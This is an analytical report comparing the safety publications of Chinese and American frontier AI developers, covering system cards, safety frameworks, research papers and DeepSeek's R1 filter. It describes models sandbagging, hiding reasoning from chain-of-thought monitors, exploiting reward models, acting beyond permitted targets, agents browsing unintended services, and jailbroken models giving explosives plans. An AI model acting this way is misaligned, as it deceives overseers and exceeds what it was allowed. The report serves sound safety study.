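# Safety publications of Chinese and American frontier AI developers

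## What counts as a safety publication, and which companies are compared?

Companies that train large AI models usually release documents with them. Some of these are about safety and describe what harm a model could do, how the company tested for it, and what the company did about the results. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observed that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety work, unlike their American counterparts, and that much of the Chinese research came from universities. The companies have released several generations of models in the two years since.

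This report compares eight frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Five are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Three are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The eight companies

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Some developers release the weights openly for anyone to download, run and modify, while others keep them closed on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Chinese coverage often calls open-weight models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that the phrase mainly refers to open weights.

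DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng held nearly 90% of the company before its first outside funding round in June 2026 and kept control afterwards, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. DeepSeek released its V4 model with open weights in April 2026, and Liang has told investors he plans to keep building open models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

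The Qwen team belongs to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group. It has released the weights of many Qwen models, but its policy on the largest ones is less settled. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the team promised in August 2026 to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. In November, the team offered Qwen4-Max Preview only by subscription and announced no plan to release its weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

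Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and develops the GLM models, most of which have open weights. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It published the weights of Kimi K3 and a technical report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models of the same name and also follows an open-weight strategy. Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong.

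Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models. Larger technology companies hold stakes in both, but neither is a subsidiary. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. All three do not release the weights of their leading models, although OpenAI and Google have released smaller open-weight models.

Models "at or near" the frontier can still differ considerably in capability. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). A Chinese model may therefore have fewer dangerous abilities for tests to detect than an American model from the same month.

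The American group was also chosen to be strong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel of seven experts graded nine companies. Another American company, xAI, received an F, as did DeepSeek. The comparison is therefore between five Chinese companies and the best American publishers, and a gap between the two groups would not necessarily apply to every company in either country.

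The core comparison excludes three large Chinese developers, mainly because their safety documents are too recent, or their releases too incomplete, to compare with the others' over several generations of models.

- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers its Seed2.1 model through its own apps and an API. Its model team, Seed, announced a separate safety department only on 13 October 2026. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relayed a report that no other frontier laboratory in China had one.
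- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. Tencent promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days".
- Baidu long kept its models closed and then began to open some of its flagships, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes. Its release of 5 November 2026, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, is a base model without conversational training, so a test of how it answers users would say little about the later chat version.

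Leaving out ByteDance and Tencent may make Chinese companies look less active than they are, because both moved towards the American pattern in the autumn of 2026.

### The kinds of document

A technical report is the paper that a developer publishes with a model, written for other engineers and mainly about architecture, training and benchmark scores. It may discuss safety in a section or a paragraph, or not at all.

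A system card sets out the safety tests a developer ran on a model, the failures it knows about and the safeguards it added, so that customers, officials and outside researchers can judge the release. A model card is often just the description on a download page. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, a model card from August 2026, gives the number of experts in the network and the size of the vocabulary. The known limitations it lists concern performance, so a heading such as "limitations" does not guarantee safety content.

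Both documents describe a single model, whereas a safety framework applies to a whole series. It is a published policy that links levels of capability to required safeguards. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the company is supposed to strengthen its protections before going further when a model reaches a predefined level of capability. Readers can then check a later system card against what the company promised.

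A standalone safety paper is mainly about safety and is published separately from any model's release documents. It may present a new method or test set, or describe a company's practices. For instance, Alibaba published a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content-screening tools. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the report.

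Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and they can reveal behaviour that developers did not test for before release. In October 2026 Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that, according to researchers, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls on the agents' internet access.

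### *Anquan*, and three kinds of safety work

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is easy to mistake one meaning for the other when reading a Chinese document. The word appears twice in the title of a draft national standard for generative AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it as "cybersecurity" in one place and "safety" in the other in its English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard deals mostly with objectionable content.

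The meaning of *anquan* is usually clear from context, and Sheehan gives two examples in which it differs. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect certain rights of citizens. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes that this passage was about large-scale threats to the public, since the leadership dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere in the same document.

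Three kinds of work need separating, whatever word a company uses for them.

Content safety means preventing outputs that are illegal, offensive, discriminatory or politically forbidden. An earlier Chinese standard, also translated by CSET, covers more than 30 risks of this kind. Some, such as algorithmic bias, are familiar in other countries too, but the standard's guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system are specific to China.

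Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from highly capable models. A typical test measures whether a model makes a dangerous biology experiment easier to carry out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, assesses seven areas of frontier risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and strategic deception.

Alignment concerns whether a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. An agent that searches for data on a service its operator never meant it to use is misaligned in this sense, even if it harms no one.

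These categories overlap. Strategic deception, for example, is on Shanghai AI Lab's list of frontier risks but is also a failure of alignment. Chinese test suites also tend to mix the categories. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked institutions, describes a test set called SALAD-Bench that covers both toxic content and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Another suite, Fangsheng, tests for gender bias, violations of "public order and morality" and, apparently, AI outputs that appeal for rights.

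A single overall safety score can hide failures in a category with few questions. Suppose a test suite has 90 questions on offensive content and 10 on weapons. A model that handles every offensive-content question properly but helps with every weapons request would score 90%, and readers would see the problem only if the company reported scores by category.

### Eight questions for every document

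The same checklist applies to every document, whatever its title or country of origin. The table sets the checklist beside launch descriptions of Tencent's Hy4, a release from outside the core group, from Sunil and Baptista and from CafeF's Vietnamese report *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026).

| Question | What to look for | Hy4 at launch, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much space does safety get? | Length of the safety part against the whole document | System card still to come |
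| Which risks did the developer test? | Content safety, frontier risk and alignment, each on its own | Cyberattacks and biology |
| Could someone else repeat the test? | Questions, tools, number of attempts, scoring rules | Details left to a later report |
| Does the developer give numbers? | Scores, ideally with sample sizes | 30.4 out of 100 on designing biology experiments; a verbal finding on cyberattacks |
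| Which rival models appear? | Named models on the same test | Clearly below the leading models in biology |
| Did outsiders test the model? | Who they were, what access they had, and when | Tencent's own security specialists |
| Could a result change the release? | A threshold fixed in advance, and someone with power to delay | No threshold reported; Tencent had kept offensive hacking material out of the training data |
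| Did the document come out with the model? | Its date against the model's | Model first, safety report later |

Anyone can count the space a document gives to safety, but this is the crudest of these measures because a short section can be more informative than a long one.

How far readers can rely on a test score depends on whether others can repeat the test. Hy4's score of 30.4 may well be reassuring, but a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can result from a weak model or from testers doing too little to bring out what the model can do. More attempts, better instructions or extra tools can raise the score, so readers need to know how hard the testers tried. The Future of Life Institute treats this as a separate indicator from whether a company runs the tests at all.

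Comparing a model's score with those of rival models helps to interpret the score, but it cannot establish that the model is safe, since the rivals may be unsafe too. An external evaluator that depends on the developer for income is not fully independent, so the Future of Life Institute's survey of companies asked about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the developer.

The question about release decisions may be the most important of the eight, because a company can test a model carefully and then launch it whatever the result. It is also the question that documents least often answer plainly. ByteDance's new safety department shows how hard the answer is to judge from outside. It has a named head and a reporting line, but 郑 points out in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release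 reviews or can have a feature paused.

Timing needs extra care with open-weight models because they can have two release dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to CafeF. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, and those people can try to train the safeguards away. A safety document published between the two dates comes too late for the first users but before the irreversible release of the weights.

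### What a missing document can and cannot prove

A company may do safety work and never publish it. Chinese model teams have mostly handled safety and alignment within their companies' general compliance systems, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Compliance staff have little reason to write research papers, and what they prepare for regulators does not have to be made public.

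The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty with its grades. It acknowledges that public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it tried to fill the gaps with a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Zhipu answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify individual claims. A detailed system card therefore does not prove good practice either, since outsiders still have to check whether the reported results hold.

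When a company publishes nothing about safety, outsiders have nothing to check, though the company may still have run safety tests. The omission is more informative when the same report describes the company's training methods at length.

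## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about safety?

All three companies publish safety documents with their major models, as well as safety frameworks and research papers. Anthropic's system cards are the longest of the release documents, and the card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers most of the eight questions in the checklist.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5, an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) has the same date, so customers could read about the risks on the day they got access.

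These system cards have grown to the length of books. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards under the pen name thezvi, put Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 150 pages (*Claude Opus 4.5*) and its card for Opus 4.8 at 244 (*Claude Opus 4.8*).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, gives an idea of how Anthropic divides the space in these documents. Fable is the public version of the model, and Mythos is a version of the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. According to the contents pages, chapters on frontier risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, agents and alignment fill 125 of the first 205 pages. Alignment alone takes up 49 pages, compared with 40 for benchmark results in coding, science and office work. Another 27 pages cover model welfare, meaning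 whether the model has interests of its own that deserve care.

The card covers training in about a page, however. Anthropic lists broad types of data, such as public web pages and text generated by other models, but gives no details of the architecture. An engineer could learn a lot about the model's behavior from the card, but almost nothing about how to build the model.

Anthropic reports its tests for content safety, frontier risk and alignment separately. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new one.

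Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, largely because it performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had counted against that model. Anthropic had described its judgement of Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain, so its judgement of Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be more certain.

The tests for Mythos 5.1 included trials run by people and automated tests. In one automated test, the model had to work with RNA sequences. In another, it had to predict whether altered versions of the shell of a virus called AAV would still package their genetic material. AAV is a common tool in gene therapy, so testers can measure a relevant skill on fairly harmless material.

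Anthropic also assesses whether a model could speed up AI research. Its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and it considers Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its scientists and engineers. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the previous model, thezvi complained that the models had become too capable for the autonomy tests, which left Anthropic relying on impressions.

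Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic's main alignment tool is an automated behavioural audit of roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. The audit measures, among other things, whether the model cooperates with misuse, misleads users or does something worrying on its own initiative. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claimed the best scores of any model so far. It had also broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

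Even so, Anthropic kept its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" for Opus 5.5. The estimate had been "very low" until the summer of 2026, when Anthropic raised it after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

The remaining tests mostly compare Opus 5.5 with earlier Claude models.

| Area | What Anthropic found |
| --- | --- |
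| Cyberattacks | As good as or better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every reported test, but no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities |
| Single harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Longer harmful conversations | Better on biological weapons; worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable to Opus 5 |
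| Election integrity | Slightly lower scores than Opus 5, within the margin of error |
| Malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents | Lowest refusal rate of the models tested |
| Simulated covert influence campaigns | A version with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test |

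Several of these results are unflattering, and a company that wanted only to advertise its model would have left them out. The refusal rate for agents describes the model alone, because Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Customers get additional protection, including a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

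Outsiders can repeat only some of the tests in Anthropic's September cards. Some tests come from outside the company, and anyone with access to the model can try those. Others need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, or access to the model's training data and internal workings, none of which Anthropic gives the public. An open-weight model is easier to check in this respect, even if its developer has published much less about it.

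Anthropic states its headline conclusions mostly in words, such as "comparable" and "slightly lower", and gives the scores in the individual chapters. Its headline safety comparisons are with its own models, so a customer can see whether Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5, but not whether it behaves better than a GPT or Gemini model. Anthropic includes rivals more often in its capability results, generally taking their figures from published reports and leaderboards.

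**Did outsiders test the model?** Anthropic names two external evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do with little human help. In its summary for the card, METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

METR had API access for 10 business days and tested the model's abilities on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well the model could reason about conceptual arguments. Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own conclusion on AI research. But METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its policy or assess the model's alignment, so its testing is not an endorsement of the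 whole card.

The results clearly affected the conditions of the release. Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.1. It also set its filters against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's protections) to block more than it considers necessary until it can reduce false alarms. Help Net Security reported that most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic plans to give verified professionals broader access.

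It is harder to know whether any result could have stopped the release. The thresholds existed before the tests, and Anthropic considers external findings in its launch decisions, but Anthropic makes the final judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How the OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents differ

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card and a much shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary covers the most important findings in seven points, so a reader with ten minutes probably learns more from OpenAI's publications than from Anthropic's.

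Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels differently and run different tests, so each company's label makes sense only within its own framework. This seriously limits comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't conclude from the two cards that Astra is dangerous and Opus 5.5 is not.

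The Critical rating affected OpenAI's internal practices as well as its customers. The company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and extended monitoring to everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it, though OpenAI's overview does not state what score a model needs to pass. Opus 5.5's safeguards mainly concern what customers can do, whereas OpenAI's overview puts more emphasis on what could go wrong before release.

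OpenAI is also more willing to quantify its alignment claims. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

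That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after an incident with its own agents. Developers can train hard against a known failure, so a score of zero does not show how Astra would behave in a situation nobody has anticipated.

One of the seven points, unfavorable to OpenAI itself, is that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

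This makes the favourable alignment results harder to interpret. Fewer flags most likely mean that Astra misbehaves less often, but a model that hides misbehaviour better would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI does not resolve the problem, but it calls for ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

OpenAI revises its card after publication too. According to the changelog (OpenAI, 2026), on 22 September the company corrected health results that a misconfigured test had distorted, updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Public corrections are good practice, but scores quoted from the card now need a date as well.

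OpenAI's system cards have generally been thinner than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with those for Anthropic's Mythos and Opus 4.7.

OpenAI sometimes gives outside testers extensive access, however. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without guard rails, and could read the raw chain of thought. In return, METR had to accept a non-disclosure agreement and get its published account approved by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR's agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, and Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed it off.

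Google DeepMind publishes a brief model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. These levels cover areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Lower alert thresholds are supposed to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

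In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, but it published less evidence for this than Anthropic does in its cards. Thezvi compared the Gemini 3 Pro document with the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out within days of it. He described Google's as a brief overview that often mentioned a test but withheld the result. He also found several cases of this in Anthropic's 150 pages.

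Google has also been late in publishing safety information. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, but the public was already using the model. That release did worse on the checklist's timing question than Opus 5.5 or Astra.

### What the three companies research

The companies published standalone safety papers before they published book-length system cards. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

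The review included papers on "safe AI development", meaning technical work to make large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely. Each paper also had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The reviewers searched the websites by hand and used a program to find preprints with relevant words in the title. They then read titles and abstracts and placed each paper in the single category that fitted best, using a language model to help check the sorting.

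The search produced 80 papers.

| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
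| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create misbehaving models on purpose, in order to study them | 1 |
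| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm that a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. Commercial interest partly explains this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its owner. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a model to judge answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. OpenAI has studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

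Delaney and colleagues also assessed which neglected topics the companies were likely to take up later, based on whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected slow progress on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless governments, charities or universities supported the work.

The total of 80 leaves out research that the companies kept private or shared in a form other than a paper. It also excludes work on content safety, governance and models already in use. The count stops in July 2024, two years before Opus 5.5 and Astra. An early version of the study missed relevant papers because of a coding error, which the three researchers corrected in September 2024.

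Two papers from 2025 show that the research agenda has changed since the 2024 count. Both study models designed or deliberately trained to misbehave, and the count had found only one such paper.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit the errors of a reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training. The model learned to give answers that the grader would score highly, whether or not they were good for the user. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all of them found the aim. The fourth could only question the model through an API and failed to find it.

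It was one exercise with four teams, so the result is suggestive at most, but it bears on how much an outside evaluation can establish. METR tested Opus 5.5 through an API. That access may be enough to find out what a model can do, but it is much less useful for finding out what a model is trying to do.

OpenAI has studied why training a model to write insecure computer code can also make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, an effect other researchers had found. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the model's internal activity before and after such training. They found patterns that corresponded to different characters, including a "toxic persona" that was especially active in the misbehaving models. Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave more, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on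 a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

A developer could watch for the pattern during training and intervene before the model reached users, although a different kind of misalignment might not produce a similar pattern.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and colleagues, sets out Google DeepMind's research plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The paper distinguishes four sources of severe harm: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by the AI, and structural problems that arise when many people and systems interact. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment because the other two depend more on ordinary engineering practice or on institutions.

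Shah and colleagues propose to prevent misuse by testing models for dangerous capabilities, then using security, restricted access and monitoring to keep those capabilities from people who would abuse them. They propose two layers of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI helping people to judge answers they could not assess alone. The second is to limit the damage if that training fails, by treating the model rather like an employee whom the company does not fully trust.

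Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to understand the inner workings of models almost completely, but it changed direction in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, explained that the team would now start from concrete safety problems and use the simplest method that worked. Disappointing results earlier that year had contributed to the change. In one comparison, a sophisticated tool for identifying concepts inside a model was worse at spotting harmful requests than a simple statistical classifier.

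A company helps other researchers when it publishes a failure of this kind. The team had invested heavily in the method, and other laboratories could otherwise have spent years learning the same thing.

### What critics object to

Critics most often complain that the companies decide for themselves what to disclose. Thezvi's remark about tests with missing results applies even to the longest model and system cards. Readers cannot tell whether a company has withheld something dangerous or just something awkward.

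Companies have good reasons to withhold some safety work. Details of a successful jailbreak help attackers, and Delaney and colleagues note that publishing some robustness research could teach adversaries how to defeat a model's protections. They also mention more self-interested reasons. Safety methods can make a model more capable, so a company may not want competitors to have them, and writing a paper takes time.

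A partial solution is to show the confidential material to someone outside the company, although the public still cannot read it. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a February version and then a revised March version, and promised to publish an updated review if changes in the revised public text materially affected its opinion.

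A second objection is that the companies test their own models, which creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and the alignment chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment. Also, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic tries to allow for this by examining the model's internal activity, but it also carries out that examination itself.

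The companies can reply that nobody else has the same access. An outsider with 10 working days could not repeat tests that fill hundreds of pages. The published results also include regressions, such as Opus 5.5's low refusal rate and Astra's greater ability to hide its reasoning. Publishing regressions does not make the assessments independent, but it is evidence that they are not only marketing.

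Anthropic prepared no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 and skipped some manual tests because the more capable Mythos had already been through them. Thezvi accepted most of this reasoning but disliked the habit. He worried that a company could hold back one model as too dangerous, then justify releasing a slightly weaker one because it adds little to the existing risk, even though the first was never safe enough to release. He did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, but he considered it a pattern to watch for.

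Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's policy previously set the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons at whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make them. Version 3.3 changed this to whether a model could replace scarce, world-class experts. Thezvi called the change "another weakening" because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and other kinds of help no longer count. He also objected that the system card described the change as a clarification, while the policy itself correctly called it a revision.

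Anthropic defends the new wording by arguing that expertise of this kind is the limiting factor in developing a new weapon. Thezvi doubts this because a weapon's developer faces many other obstacles, and a model that removed several of them could still be dangerous. The dispute matters for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2 partly because the model's failings limit how well it can substitute for scarce experts.

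### The weaker promises to pause

The sharpest criticism concerns what the companies would do if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

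Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's framework treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because the company believes they achieve little if only one developer adopts them.

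The argument for such conditions is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. That worry is reasonable, but the conditions make the promise weakest when it is most needed, in a close race between developers with dangerous models. They also make the promise harder to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has paused but would struggle to establish whether its lead was "significant".

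A safety framework can still impose some limits without an unconditional pause. Anthropic still attaches safeguards to its thresholds, such as the restrictions on Opus 5.5's biological and cybersecurity work. According to Help Net Security, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI development should go no faster than safety practices allow, while also describing this approach as a way to remain competitive with China. Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after the company called for the industry to pace itself.

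## What has DeepSeek published about the safety of its models?

DeepSeek's main safety publication is a report in the supplement to its paper on R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report describes an external filter that DeepSeek uses with the model and gives test results with and without the filter. Almost all the tests concern content safety. DeepSeek has also written about agents that cheat during training, most recently in September 2026.

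### A safety report that came after the model

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, both built on the same base model. DeepSeek made R1 by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic.

The current version of the R1 paper, by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), gives the safety scores for both models. It compares the two models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and takes some results from a public leaderboard as it stood in April. DeepSeek must therefore have added the comparison after publishing the preprint in January. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature in September. By then people had downloaded R1's weights 10.9 million times, according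 to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

These tests came too late to influence the release of R1.

The safety report takes up about 11 of the 83 pages in Nature's supplement. In the paper's two-paragraph ethics statement, DeepSeek concedes that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical. It adds that anyone with the weights could train the protections away. DeepSeek rates the model's safety without the filter as "moderate", about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its safety with the filter as "superior".

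DeepSeek also explains how it trained R1 to avoid harmful answers. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model. This model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer, whereas the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer. DeepSeek used both kinds of score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

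### The filter around R1

People who use R1 through DeepSeek's own service get an extra layer of protection, which the company calls a risk control system. It works in two steps:

1. After each turn of a conversation, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. A match marks the exchange as potentially unsafe.
2. The system sends the marked question and answer to V3, together with instructions to act as a content reviewer. V3 checks the answer against 11 standards and lists any that it violates. The system then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

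DeepSeek publishes the reviewer's instructions in full, so readers can see what the company counts as unsafe. Many of the standards would be familiar to an American developer, such as those on discrimination, violence, pornography, invented personal data, bad medical advice, and false promises to call a customer or sign a contract. Others are closer to China's content rules. Answers must comply with local policies and "public order and good morals", and must not predict earthquakes or stock-market crashes or teach users to bypass network restrictions.

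The standard for illegal activity covers weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking as well as gambling and drug use. The reviewer has no separate scale for severity, so an answer about a biological weapon would get the same code as a tip on illegal betting.

### Six public benchmarks

DeepSeek first compared its models with four others on six public test sets, on which higher scores are better. Together, the sets cover dangerous requests, social bias, offensive language, privacy, copyright and excessive refusals.

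| Model | Average of the six (%) | HarmBench only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 83.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 95.3 | 83.0 |
| V3 with filter | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| V3 alone | 91.5 | 67.0 |
| R1 with filter | 95.0 | 89.3 |
| R1 alone | 85.9 | 35.0 |

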